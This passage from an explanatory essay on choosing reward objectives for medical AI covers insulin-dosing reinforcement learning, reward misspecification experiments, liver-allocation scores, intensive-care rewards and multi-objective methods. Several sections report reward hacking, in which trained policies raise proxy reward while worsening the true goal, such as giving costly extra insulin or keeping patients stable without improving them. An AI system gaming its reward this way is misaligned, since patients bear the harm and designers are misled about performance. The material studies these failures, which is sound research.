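| Dosing by hand | Yes | 8.34 | 2.60% | 23.85% | 0.26% |
| Standard controller | Yes | 8.31 | 3.23% | 18.74% | 0.00% |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | 4.24 | 0.00% | 22.36% | 0.00% |

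In the paper's headline result, reinforcement learning nearly halved risk compared with dosing by hand, from 8.34 to 4.24, but this required the patient to announce meals. Without announcements, risk fell by about a quarter relative to the standard controller.

With or without meal announcements, the trained system spent less time than the standard controller at low blood sugar levels and more time at high ones, as it was rewarded for doing. The size of the improvement also depends on the measure used. When patients announced meals, reinforcement learning kept them in the healthy range 77.1% of the time, nearly the same as the standard controller's 76.5%, but its median risk was half as high. A doctor worried about a sudden collapse would prefer the trained system, though one worried about thirty years of high sugar might hesitate.

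Average risk was also a poor way to choose between versions of the same system. Performance fluctuated during training, so Fox and colleagues had to pick which version to keep. When they kept the last one, almost half of the test runs ended in catastrophic failure. When they kept the version with the lowest average risk on a separate set of validation runs, nearly a fifth still did. The failure rate dropped to 0.07% only when they first discarded every version under which glucose had fallen below 30 mg/dL in validation. A low average can include a few catastrophic failures, so they had to check for those separately, as ACCORD's committee did with deaths.

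Even then, small tests missed the danger. The policies that they had adapted from one patient to another failed catastrophically in 20 of 9,000 ten-day runs. A smaller test, covering more than 12 years of simulated data, found no failures at all. (The virtual patients never eat something sugary when they feel their sugar dropping, as real ones do, so some of these failures would be avoidable in life.)

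Fox and colleagues also pointed out that their reward puts no price on insulin, and that a system might use too much of it.

### A patient who has to pay for her insulin

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, turned this warning into an experiment. Theirs was an early systematic study of *reward hacking*, in which a system gains more proxy reward while doing worse on what the proxy stands for. They worked with four simulated environments: road traffic, an epidemic, the glucose simulator and an Atari video game. In these they set up nine pairs of rewards, a proxy and a true one. For each pair they trained neural networks of different sizes on the proxy and scored them on the true reward. (The networks only chose actions such as doses or accelerations, and were tiny next to a modern language model.)

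The researchers sorted the faults in their proxies into three kinds. In *misweighting*, the proxy includes the right factors but gives them the wrong relative importance. In an *ontological* fault, the proxy uses different quantities to capture the same concept, such as the average speed of cars in place of commuting time. In a *scope* fault, the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. A glucose score that ignored the night would be an example.

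The true reward dropped in five of the nine cases. Misweighting caused a drop in one of its four cases, ontological faults in three of their four, and the fault of scope in its only case. Pan and colleagues chose the cases, so these counts can't be used to estimate how often each kind of fault does harm in practice. In four of the five drops, the true reward fell suddenly once the networks passed a certain size, so a designer who tested only small networks would have had little warning.

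In the glucose case, the proxy was a measure of glycaemic risk, much like the one Fox and colleagues used. The true reward was the expected cost of treatment to a patient with little money, at $1,350 for an emergency visit after an episode of low blood sugar and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Larger networks reduced the risk of low blood sugar more than smaller ones did, but they gave more insulin, and the total cost rose.

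At those prices, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin. The virtual patients need between 16 and 60 units a day, so 4,200 units would last the heaviest user more than two months and the lightest almost nine. The bill rose, so the extra insulin must have prevented fewer than one visit for every 4,200 units. Having fewer frightening episodes may be worth the extra cost to a patient who can afford insulin, but a patient who has to ration it may end up taking less than the system assumes.

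Pan and colleagues classed this as an ontological fault, but money and glycaemic risk hardly measure the same concept, so it looks more like an omitted factor. The bill is also a strange choice for the true measure of a patient's interests. Severe low blood sugar counts for no more than the price of the visit, and the prices Pan and colleagues give include nothing for the complications of high blood sugar.

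### Lockdowns before anyone is visibly ill

The epidemic simulator models the spread of COVID-19 through a population based on Austin, Texas. Each day the system receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and decides whether to raise, lower or keep the level of restrictions, which has five settings. The proxy reward covers public health and the economy, and the true reward also includes the political downside of restrictions.

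Small networks waited longer before tightening the rules. Larger ones imposed strict restrictions early, while hospitals still had few cases, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The larger networks did better on health and the economy, but their true reward was lower because people may resent or resist strict rules when they see no sign of an emergency. When Pan and colleagues gave the networks better information by increasing random testing in the population, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly.

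Whether this policy is a failure depends on how heavily political cost counts. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) lists the weights in its version of the simulator as 10 for infections, 0.1 for the level of restrictions, 0.01 for smooth changes and, in the true reward only, 10 for political cost. If the weight on political cost were zero, the true reward would be identical to the proxy, and the early lockdowns, which a public-health official might well prefer, would count as a success.

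In the same simulator, Pan and colleagues also tried a proxy that included every factor but gave too little weight to health, and the true reward did not drop. Unlike the wrong weight in the four-factor example, this one was apparently too close to the right weight to matter, or the best policy was much the same with either weight.

### Why a good correlation is no protection

Pan and colleagues tested whether a quick check against the true reward would have exposed these proxies as bad. They took one policy from the first 1% of training and another from the point where the proxy reward was highest, ran each 30 times, and calculated the correlation between the proxy and true rewards across the runs. The correlation was positive in every case they tested except one, a traffic case. Training weakened the correlation, but it stayed high.

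The true reward can fall despite a positive correlation because the correlation compares runs of a single policy. In a week when a patient eats small meals, she may need little insulin and have steady glucose, so cost and risk are both low. In a week of large meals, both may be high. The correlation doesn't measure how her bill changes when training replaces the policy with one that gives more insulin every week.

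Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, based a definition of reward hacking on this pattern. They start from a base policy, an ordinary way of acting that people already find tolerable. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The definition excludes a reward that was never related to the goal, and it sets a clear threshold for failure, although checking that threshold requires some way of measuring the true reward.

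In all five environments studied, including the epidemic and glucose simulators, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy alone made the true reward worse than the base policy's. In the epidemic simulator, the base policy scored −12.3 on the true reward, the policy trained on the proxy scored −29.6, and the policy trained directly on the true reward scored −2.7.

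### Exchanging the proxy and the truth

In the glucose simulator, Pan and colleagues used the patient's health as the proxy reward and cost as the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues swapped the two. Liu and colleagues kept the swap in their April 2026 paper, with the patient's expected cost as the proxy and Magni risk as the true reward. The designer, not the simulator, determines which is the real goal, so a result reported as reward hacking in one paper could be the intended behaviour in another.

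Leaving health out of the objective is a more serious mistake than leaving out cost. A policy that minimises risk but ignores cost gives the patient a larger bill and fewer dangerous lows, while one that minimises cost but ignores health gives her less insulin than she needs. Laidlaw and colleagues measured the second case. The policy trained only to save money scored −599 thousand on health, about eight times as bad as the base policy's −72.6 thousand. A policy trained on health itself scored −43.4 thousand.

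The doses need not look alarming one at a time. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate a policy that tends to give only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range, because the shortfalls accumulate. A reviewer who compared individual doses with normal practice could easily approve every one of them. (Both papers use the simulator mainly to test remedies, most of which work by keeping the trained policy close to the base policy.)

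A designer could include both cost and risk, and perhaps several measures of health. The simulator offers several possible health features, but Liu and colleagues used only one. They note that choosing a suitable combination is difficult without knowing what a clinician is trying to achieve.

The simulator models how glucose enters the blood and how insulin removes it, so the weight gain and extra appointments seen in ACCORD could not appear in it, whatever the reward. Someone must have thought to include a factor in the simulator before an experiment of this kind can show that the factor gets worse when the reward omits it.

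### Patients unlike the ones in training

The systems described so far dosed the patient, or the kind of patient, they trained on. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested dosing on patients who differed from those in training. Their simulator covers type 1 diabetes and type 2 diabetes with and without a pump. The system recommends insulin and meals, and the virtual patients do not always comply. The design also penalises very frequent interventions, which partly accounts for the burden of treatment that Fox and colleagues' reward left out.

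Kwon and colleagues trained eight algorithms designed for safety. Each has a reward to maximise and a *constraint*, a limit it must respect even when breaking it would bring more reward. For each combination of diabetes type and age group, they trained the algorithms on one virtual patient and tested them on nine others. The new patients differed in ways that a system cannot observe directly, such as how strongly their bodies respond to insulin.

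On the training patients, seven of the eight algorithms kept glucose in the healthy range for 83 to 89% of the time. On new patients, this fell to 74 to 78%, and scores on a risk index similar to Magni's rose from 3.3–4.8 to 5.7–6.6. Kwon and colleagues give a risk index below 5 and more than 80% of time in range as examples of the safety requirements. The averages for all seven algorithms met both requirements on the training patients and missed both on the new ones. The eighth algorithm kept even its training patients in range only 37% of the time.

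Training on a single patient is a harsh test, and a developer with records from thousands of people would probably see a smaller drop. But other algorithms have the same difficulty. When Fox and colleagues moved a policy from one virtual patient to others of the same age group without further training, its median risk was 10.3, worse than the standard controller's 8.9. Half a year of the new patient's data lowered it to about 8.0. Kwon and colleagues' result is more worrying in one respect, because their algorithms had explicit safety limits and appeared to respect them. A filter that predicts each dose's effect and steers the system away from dangerous doses recovered some of the loss for most of the algorithms, again in simulation.

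The drop occurred because the patient's body changed while the objective stayed the same, so it has a different cause from the failures in the epidemic and the insulin bill. The two problems can make each other worse. An omitted factor that is harmless in one virtual patient may still do harm in a patient who needs three times as much insulin and has to pay for it.

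## Choosing the outcome that stands for health

Developers who work from hospital records have to pick an outcome that the records contain, such as a bill, a death or a date of discharge. This choice, made before training begins, largely determines which patients a system favours.

### Spending as a measure of need

US health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs who could be offered extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one that was typical of the industry and affected millions of patients. Its risk score predicted what each patient's care would cost. Cost is a tempting proxy for need because sick people generally cost more to treat and the bills are already on file.

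Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score and showed more signs of uncontrolled illness. The researchers traced this gap to the choice of spending as the outcome to predict. Health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients because Black patients have less access to care, so an accurate forecast of spending underestimates their need.

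Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes and heart disease. One sees several specialists and receives care costing $12,000 a year. The other can't get time off work for appointments and receives care costing $8,000. A system that ranks patients by predicted cost would prioritise the first patient for extra help, even though that patient already gets more care. Better data or a better model would only reproduce the difference in cost more accurately.

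Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Retraining the algorithm to predict illness might achieve only part of that increase, because people who rarely see a doctor have few recorded diagnoses as well as low medical bills.

This algorithm only made predictions, unlike the optimisers in the theorems. The harm came from what its developers chose to predict, and from health systems using the prediction to decide who got help.

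### Five years of survival

Survival seems a safer choice than cost, but a designer still has to decide how many years to count. In 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, began to rank adults waiting for a liver by Transplant Benefit Score, which estimates how much longer a patient would live with the liver on offer than without it. PSC Support's *National Liver Offering Scheme introduced* lists inputs including the patient's age, time on the waiting list and blood tests, along with features of the donor. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the aims are to gain more years of life from the available livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list.

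The calculation covers only five years, because longer-term data were lacking when the scheme began. A 30-year-old who would live three years without a transplant and 35 with one gains 32 years, but only two of those fall within the five-year window. A 65-year-old who would live one year without a transplant and 12 with one gains 11 years, four of them within the window. The older patient gets the liver, even though the younger one would gain nearly three times as many years.

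That may still be the right decision that day, since the older patient can't wait and another liver may come for the younger one. But if most people who receive a liver live for at least five years, the ranking depends almost entirely on how soon each patient would die without one. The younger patient can keep ranking below sicker new arrivals until she is as sick as they are.

Seven patient organisations made this objection in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response to the scheme's five-year review. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that doctors typically diagnose in a patient's twenties or thirties. The response also quotes a 2024 modelling study by Attia, Webb and colleagues, which found that the score predicts more benefit for some older patients who are too well to qualify for the UK waiting list than for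 many younger patients with severe disease. Greater urgency can't explain the older patients' higher scores, because they were less ill, so the way the score uses age appears to be a problem in its own right.

The patient organisations also describe an unintended consequence for people with hepatocellular carcinoma, a common liver cancer, and cite a 2023 article in *The Lancet* whose title describes the algorithm's output as implausible. Cancer is hard to handle with a score based on survival, because a patient's liver may still work fairly well while the tumour grows towards the point where a transplant can no longer help. That point may come long before death. NHS Blood and Transplant adjusted the algorithm for these patients, but in April 2025 the organisations were still asking whether the adjustment had worked.

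The score also leaves out how patients feel while they wait. One patient who received a liver at 39 had waited more than three years, unable to work or do much besides nap on the sofa. Another itched so severely that they could hardly sleep. Neither problem raises a patient's score unless it also hastens death.

The organisations accept that fewer people have died waiting since the scheme began, and that NHS Blood and Transplant never meant it to equalise waiting times. So the scheme has done much of what its designers intended, and the dispute is mostly about whether they chose the right goal.

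NHS Blood and Transplant has revised the score several times. Its *NLOS 90 month monitoring report* records new estimates in October 2022. In May 2023 the organisation set the weight on being a hospital inpatient to zero for patients without cancer, although that factor was statistically significant. A factor can help predict survival even if people don't want it used to decide who gets a liver.

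Larger changes have been slower. According to *NLOS*, PSC Support's statement of September 2025, the draft review recommended that the scheme stop using age as an unadjusted variable, include quality of life, and let patients appeal against their priority. PSC Support welcomed the recommendations but complained that earlier changes had gone unimplemented for more than five years. The allocation policy that NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) brought into force that October lists two changes, neither of them to the score. One concerns the number of livers a centre can accept at once, and the other the rules for splitting a liver. In November, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) reported that work on the likely impact of the recommendations was under way.

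Transplant centres choose who receives livers from donors who died after their circulation stopped, so the national score does not determine who gets them. PSC Support calls this discretion a lifeline because doctors can use it to help patients whom the national ranking serves badly.

### The price of a failed transplant

A system trained by reinforcement learning needs a reward for every outcome, so its designers must put numbers on choices that the UK score leaves implicit. *Liver transplant donor-recipient matching with offline reinforcement learning* (Melehy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained on US records of more than 43,000 people waiting for a liver. The system's options at each step were to transplant the liver on offer, wait, or remove the patient from the list.

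| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Transplant, with patient and liver surviving one year | +1 |
| Transplant, with liver failure or death within a year | −4 |
| Removal from the list after recovery | +1 |
| Death on the list, or removal as too ill | −1 |
| Waiting when offered a liver that later failed | +1 |
| Waiting when offered a liver that surgeons discarded | +0.25 |

Waiting also earned or lost points as the patient's MELD score, a measure of liver disease based on blood tests, fell or rose.

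Melehy and colleagues made a failed transplant the worst outcome because it leads to at least two deaths, the recipient's and that of someone else who could have had the liver. A successful transplant earns the system 1 point, a failed one loses it 4, and letting a patient die without a transplant loses it 1. Leaving aside the points for waiting, a transplant with probability p of success is worth p − 4(1 − p) on average. For a patient who is certain to die without one, that is better than −1 only if p is above 60%, so the system should refuse her a liver if she has an even chance of surviving with it. The team also tried penalties of 2 and 8 for a failed transplant, which would put the threshold at 33% and 78%.

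The system receives the same reward for a successful transplant as for a recovery without one, so it favours neither. In a simulation where each liver could be used only once, the system gave transplants to 67% of the patients who had actually recovered without one. These patients would have faced major surgery and lifelong drugs for no benefit, and used livers that others needed.

In the main test, the system avoided 73% of the pairings that had failed. It found a liver for 93% of the patients whose transplants had succeeded, and for 47% of the patients who had died waiting or become too ill. But that test let the system offer the same liver to several patients, and even in the stricter simulation livers were far less scarce than in reality. Melehy and colleagues say the system is not ready for use.

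The window here is one year, even shorter than in the UK scheme. A transplant that gives a patient 40 more years earns the same reward as one that gives 13 months. The study also excluded patients who had received extra priority points, most of them for liver cancer, so it can't show how this reward would treat the group that caused difficulty in the UK.

### One result after hundreds of decisions

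Survival plainly matters in intensive care, where many patients are close to death, but it is a poor signal for an AI system to learn from. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, used Dutch records of COVID-19 patients on ventilators, whose stays averaged 12.8 days. A system that acts every hour makes about 300 decisions in that time and then learns only whether the patient lived. Survival also depends on more than the treatment. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, point out that a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite the best.

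Some researchers have used survival as the only reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) reviews 21 studies, including one by Komorowski and others on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Komorowski's system learned doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, with the single goal of keeping patients alive for 90 days. Liu, See and colleagues object that much of what happens in those 90 days happens outside intensive care, and that doctors also care about other outcomes, such as kidney failure. The system would have received the full reward for a patient who survived but needed dialysis for life.

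Xu and colleagues stopped counting deaths earlier, at discharge from intensive care. They argue that a system penalised for a death 60 days after discharge may wrongly learn that stabilising and discharging the patient was a mistake. But with their cut-off, a patient who dies the day after leaving counts as a success.

Most designers add intermediate rewards every few hours, based on organ function, blood pressure or an estimate of risk. *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models* (Parbhoo, Gottesman and colleagues, 2018) used the estimated risk of dying in hospital. At every four-hour step, its sepsis system received a penalty equal to the log odds of death, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. The penalty is zero at a 50% risk and −2.2 at a 10% risk. Because the system minimises the penalty, a negative value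 counts as a reward.

Because the log odds are added up over time, every extra four hours at a 10% risk improves the total by another 2.2 points (a little less for later steps, because of discounting), even if the patient is getting no better. A system that could choose the length of stay could therefore raise its total by keeping stable patients in hospital longer. Parbhoo and colleagues planned only 20 hours ahead, always in five steps, so their system had little opportunity to do so.

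Rewards for single readings have the same weakness as any surrogate endpoint. Xu and colleagues give the example of a reward of one point whenever average blood pressure is between 70 and 80. A system can earn that point with vasopressors whether or not the patient is recovering. The 2020 review describes a morphine study whose reward was highest when the patient had no pain and a normal heart and breathing rate. The trained system tended to prescribe more morphine than the doctors had. The review cites evidence that continuous dosing relieves pain at least as well without more short-term harm, so the higher doses may have been justified. But the reward as described would not account for dependence that appeared weeks later.

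### The same patients with different weights

Designers who include both survival and intermediate readings in a reward must decide how much each counts. Roggeveen and colleagues tested how much that decision matters. Their system chose a ventilator's oxygen concentration and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. The intermediate reward was based on how well the lungs exchanged oxygen and carbon dioxide, and the final reward combined survival, length of stay and where the patient went after hospital.

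They trained models with six weightings of the two parts, from 0.25 to 8, and obtained 138,240 policies. Of these, 17,182 scored well with the weighting used to train them. When the researchers rescored those policies with the other five weightings, 44% no longer did well. The patients and the components of the reward were the same throughout, so a developer who had tested only one weighting would not have seen that so many of the policies depended on it.

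Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a policy can do well under all six weightings and still neglect something none of them includes. One model whose policies passed was biased against a particular combination of high pressure and high oxygen. The researchers found this bias by looking at how the model rated individual settings, and thought it might rule the model out for clinical use. All the scores were also estimated from past records, and such estimates become unreliable when a policy recommends something doctors rarely did.

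### Rewards written by a language model

Xu and colleagues tried to make the design of such rewards less arbitrary by handing much of it to a language model. Their method, medR, gives the model statistics on each measurement in the records and asks it to choose the important ones, with reasons. Clinicians check the choices. The language model then writes several candidate reward functions as computer code, all with the same basic form:

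reward = health score after the step − health score before it − cost of the treatment

The health score is higher when the chosen readings are closer to normal. Old readings count for less, since a normal heart rate from 12 hours ago is weak evidence of the patient's condition now. The penalty for treatment makes the system choose the gentler of two treatments that have the same effect. The health score also shrinks as the stay goes on, to discourage needlessly long stays.

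Xu and colleagues leave death out of this reward and use patient survival to choose among the candidates instead. They score each candidate on how closely its total reward follows survival and stable organ function in real patients, whether it gives credit for decisions based on stale data, and whether it favours efficient treatment. From the Pareto front of these three scores, they pick the candidate closest to the ideal on all three.

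The comparison of medR with conventional rewards used records of 7,501 patients with sepsis, 2,168 on ventilators and 857 on dialysis. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better.

| Source of the decisions | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Policy trained on survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Policy trained on intermediate readings only | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
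| Policy trained on both | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| Policy trained with medR (using GPT-4) | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

The paper's headline result for sepsis is a 77% improvement on doctors, but by the same calculation, the policy trained on intermediate readings alone improved on them by 76%. In dialysis, medR performed almost the same as survival alone, and the margins of error were very wide. It was clearly better than all three conventional rewards only for ventilation.

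Xu and colleagues calculated the scores with a reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, so the table shows how well each policy met that model's criteria for good treatment and doesn't directly measure deaths. A policy trained on one language model's reward may have an advantage when it is scored with another's. The doctors came last in all three tasks, by a wide margin. It seems more likely that they were trying to achieve something the test reward doesn't measure than that they really were much worse than every policy.

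Xu and colleagues also report reward hacking by the policies trained on both survival and intermediate readings. They argue that such a policy can earn reward for stability by keeping a patient safe without making her better. They infer this from low scores for efficiency and overall performance. The evidence is thin for dialysis, where the overall score was almost the same as medR's. The mechanism is still plausible. It resembles the incentive in Parbhoo's log odds, and medR's formula removes it by rewarding only improvement.

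But the shrinking health score can create the opposite incentive. Ignoring treatment costs and discounting, a patient whose readings improve from 0.3 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 earns a total reward of 0.6 if she recovers before the score starts to shrink. If she recovers so slowly that the score has shrunk to a tenth, her final 0.9 counts as 0.09 and the total is −0.21. A patient who started at 0.3 and died on the first day with readings at 0.2 would score −0.1, better than the slow recovery. How often this happens in practice depends on how steeply the language model's code shrinks the score. Checking candidate rewards against survival should exclude the worst of them, but the correlations for the chosen rewards were 0.60 to 0.69, so many individual patients could still score higher for a worse outcome.

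### Shorter stays and fewer tests

Hospitals record length of stay for every patient, and most patients would rather go home sooner. Roggeveen and colleagues wanted to measure quality of life but had too little information about patients after discharge, so they used length of stay instead. But a five-day stay can end in recovery, premature discharge, or death. Their reward also included survival and the patient's destination, which distinguishes some of these cases, but a reward based on length of stay alone would be the same for all three.

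The number of admissions avoided has the same defect. If a system advises patients by telephone, an avoided admission would count the same whether the system helped someone with heart failure manage their fluids or told someone with chest pain to stay at home.

Researchers can reward a system for using less treatment or testing if they also reward it for achieving what the treatment or test was meant to achieve. The 2020 review describes a system for taking patients off ventilators that lost points for every additional hour of ventilation. Removing the ventilator too early is dangerous, so the designers gave points for removal only if the patient's vital signs and laboratory results were steady and normal afterwards. The reward did not count whether the breathing tube had to be put back, which is a direct sign that removal came too soon. Even so, patients whose actual treatment agreed most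 closely with the system's advice needed the tube back least often. This result is encouraging, but those patients may have been easier to treat.

Another study in the review penalised its system for every blood test it ordered. That penalty alone would teach a system to order no tests, so the designers also rewarded necessary tests and encouraged testing when a patient's condition changed suddenly. The trained system ordered 27% fewer lactate tests and 44% fewer white-cell counts than doctors had, while keeping most of the useful information. It learned from past records of patients with sepsis, and as of the 2020 review nobody had tested any such system prospectively in intensive care.

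## Ways to combine several health factors in one objective

The liver-transplant and ventilator systems combine factors in the simplest way, by giving each one a number and adding the numbers up. Other methods can lead to a different treatment for the same patient, even with the same measurements.

### Weighted sums

A *weighted sum* multiplies each factor by a fixed weight and adds the results. With factors scored x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the objective is:

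w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If every weight is positive, the option with the highest weighted sum is always on the Pareto front. The same is true of the highest-scoring option under any objective that rises with every factor. A weighted sum also suits reinforcement learning because the system can receive a single number after every step.

A weighted sum may be unable to select some options on the Pareto front, whatever the weights. Suppose a doctor scores three drugs out of ten, first for relief of symptoms and then for freedom from side effects. A strong drug scores (9, 1), a mild one (1, 9) and a moderate one (4, 4). Neither of the others beats the moderate drug on both factors. Let w be the weight on symptoms and 1 − w the weight on side effects. The strong drug's total is 1 + 8w, the mild drug's is 9 − 8w, and the moderate drug's is always 4. The first two totals always add up to 10, so at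 least one of them is 5 or more, and the moderate drug never wins, even though plenty of patients would choose it.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that, in general, no weights select the options where the front curves inwards. A designer who tries only weighted sums may therefore never learn that a balanced treatment exists. In the earlier four-factor example, equal weights selected the balanced option because the front bulged outwards.

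A small change in the weights can also change which drug the objective selects. It selects the strong drug if w is 0.51 and the mild drug if w is 0.49, so two doctors who almost agree about the weights would get different prescriptions.

The weighted sum has some merit here. Choosing between the strong and mild drugs by coin toss gives an average of (5, 5), which beats the moderate drug on both factors, so a hospital that cares only about its averages has no reason to use the moderate drug. But each patient gets either (9, 1) or (1, 9).

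### Scores with diminishing returns

A weighted sum assumes that enough of one factor makes up for a shortage of any other. Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, objects that eating does not make up for having nothing to drink. Economists call goods that are useful only together, such as left and right shoes, perfect complements.

A designer can account for this by transforming the scores before adding them, so that each further point counts for less. The table shows the three drugs' results under several formulas, with equal weights.

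| Formula | Strong (9, 1) | Moderate (4, 4) | Mild (1, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Sum of square roots | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of natural logarithms | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Lower of the two scores | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The drugs tie with square roots, but the moderate drug wins with logarithms, which flatten faster. So the shape of the curve can matter as much as the weights. Logarithms also fall without limit as a score approaches zero, so a score close enough to zero on any one factor can rule out a drug. That seems right for breathing but not for convenience. Taking the lower score protects the worst factor but ignores everything else, so it ranks a drug scoring (2, 2) above one scoring (1.9, 10).

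The result also depends on when the system applies the curve. Suppose a patient alternates weekly between the strong and mild drugs. If the system takes logarithms of each week's scores and adds them, alternating gets 4.4 over the fortnight and the moderate drug gets 5.5. If it adds the scores first and takes logarithms of the totals, alternating gets 4.6 and the moderate drug 4.2. The second method is reasonable if a good week makes up for a bad one, but not if a week of severe side effects would make the patient stop treatment. Reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards step by step, as in the first method. A designer who wants the second has to give the system a running total of each factor.

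### Leaving the choice to the clinician

In *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, the system receives a separate reward for each factor after each action. *Evolving Robust Policy Coverage Sets in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* describes how a separate function then combines these rewards according to a user's preferences. The system can learn policies for many preferences in advance, ideally covering the whole Pareto front, and a clinician can choose among them for each patient.

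*Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (Bansal and Sharma, 2025) compared three multi-objective algorithms with three ordinary ones on MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. The two objectives were survival and a short stay. Two of the ordinary algorithms, CQL and DDQN, learned from a reward that gave each objective a weight of 0.5, and the third imitated the doctors' decisions. The multi-objective algorithms took the weights as an input, so a user could change them without retraining.

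Bansal and Sharma judge PEDA DT the best of the three. It uses a transformer, the type of network used in language models. They tested 11 weightings and estimated each policy's performance from the records in two ways. Importance sampling gives more weight to past patients whose treatment resembled what the policy would have chosen. Fitted Q evaluation trains a model to predict the rewards the policy would collect.

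| Estimate | Weight on survival | PEDA DT | CQL | DDQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0 | 0.909 | 0.883 | 0.664 |
| Importance sampling | 0.2 | 0.746 | 0.883 | 0.664 |
| Importance sampling | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.883 | 0.664 |
| Importance sampling | 1 | 0.913 | 0.883 | 0.664 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0 | 0.588 | 0.590 | 0.567 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.2 | 0.612 | 0.572 | 0.569 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.546 | 0.571 |
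| Fitted Q evaluation | 1 | 0.529 | 0.502 | 0.574 |

Bansal and Sharma conclude that the multi-objective approach is promising and more flexible than fixed weights, but their scores support this less clearly. CQL scored higher than PEDA DT under importance sampling at 5 of the 11 weightings, even though CQL's own weights never changed. PEDA DT led when survival had a weight of 0.6 or more, but only by 0.02 to 0.03, and the confidence intervals around its scores there were 0.27 to 0.77 wide. DDQN's ranking also depends on the estimation method. When only survival counts, it scores far below PEDA DT under importance sampling but above it under fitted Q evaluation.

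The benchmark shows that one trained system can accept different weights at the bedside, but not whether a patient would do better as a result. It also represents preferences as pairs of weights, so it does not test whether these algorithms can find an option like the moderate drug.

A menu of policies becomes harder to use as the number of factors grows. Suppose a doctor has 100 treatments whose scores on each factor are random and unrelated. With two factors, about five of the treatments lie on the Pareto front on average. With ten factors, more than 90 do, because hardly any treatment beats another on all ten. Real scores are not random, but a clinician weighing many factors may still find that the Pareto front eliminates very few treatments.

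Schizophrenia suits such methods because drugs that control its symptoms can cause weight gain and other side effects. CATIE, a large US trial funded by the National Institute of Mental Health, compared antipsychotic drugs under conditions close to ordinary care. According to *A case study of SMART attributes*, the trial randomly assigned patients to one of five drugs and recorded their symptoms and quality of life. If a patient wanted to stop the first drug, the trial randomly assigned one of five second treatments, with probabilities that depended on the first drug and the reason for stopping. The data therefore cover a sequence of treatment choices and record whether patients stopped a drug because it didn't work or because they couldn't tolerate it.

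Lizotte and colleagues worked on data from schizophrenia trials in which symptoms, weight gain and quality of life must be traded off against one another. Laber and colleagues proposed set-valued recommendations, in which the system offers several treatments when the outcomes conflict. For example, if one drug relieves symptoms better and another causes less weight gain, both stay in the set, while a third that is worse on both counts is excluded. The patient and doctor then choose from the set without having to state any weights. But a sequence of treatments is harder to plan this way, because the value of the first drug depends on which later option the patient would pick.

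### Limits and forbidden treatments

Designers may not want some factors traded at all. They can set a constraint and let the system optimise only within it:

maximise expected benefit, subject to expected harm ≤ limit

A large penalty discourages a harmful action but does not rule it out. Suppose a system earns 1 point for each day of good pain control and loses 50 for prescribing a dangerous combination of drugs. If it predicts 60 extra good days from the combination, it will prescribe it. A penalty of 1,000 makes this less likely, but enough predicted benefit can still outweigh it. The penalty has even less effect if it applies to the bad outcome instead of the prescription. If an overdose loses the system 1,000 points and happens once in 1,000 prescriptions, it lowers the average reward per prescription by only 1 point, the value of a single good day. In the insulin simulator, Fox and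 colleagues' penalty of 100,000 points made catastrophic failures rarer but did not eliminate them.

A designer can instead remove the dangerous combination from the list of actions, a technique called action masking. The system then can't choose that combination, whatever benefit it predicts.

Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues (2025) combined bonuses, penalties and masking in *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations*. Medicaid is the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Their system advises care teams that help some patients with both social and medical problems. It recommends one of nine actions for the team to take next, including mental health support, help with food or housing, and watchful waiting.

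The system loses reward when a patient visits an emergency department or is admitted to hospital. It gains reward when the patient's calculated risk falls, when it avoids an acute event, and when its recommendation matches the patient's main type of risk. The bonus for avoiding an event depends on the patient's risk beforehand. Penalties discourage unsafe choices, and a mask removes actions that break clinical rules or don't suit the patient's current state.

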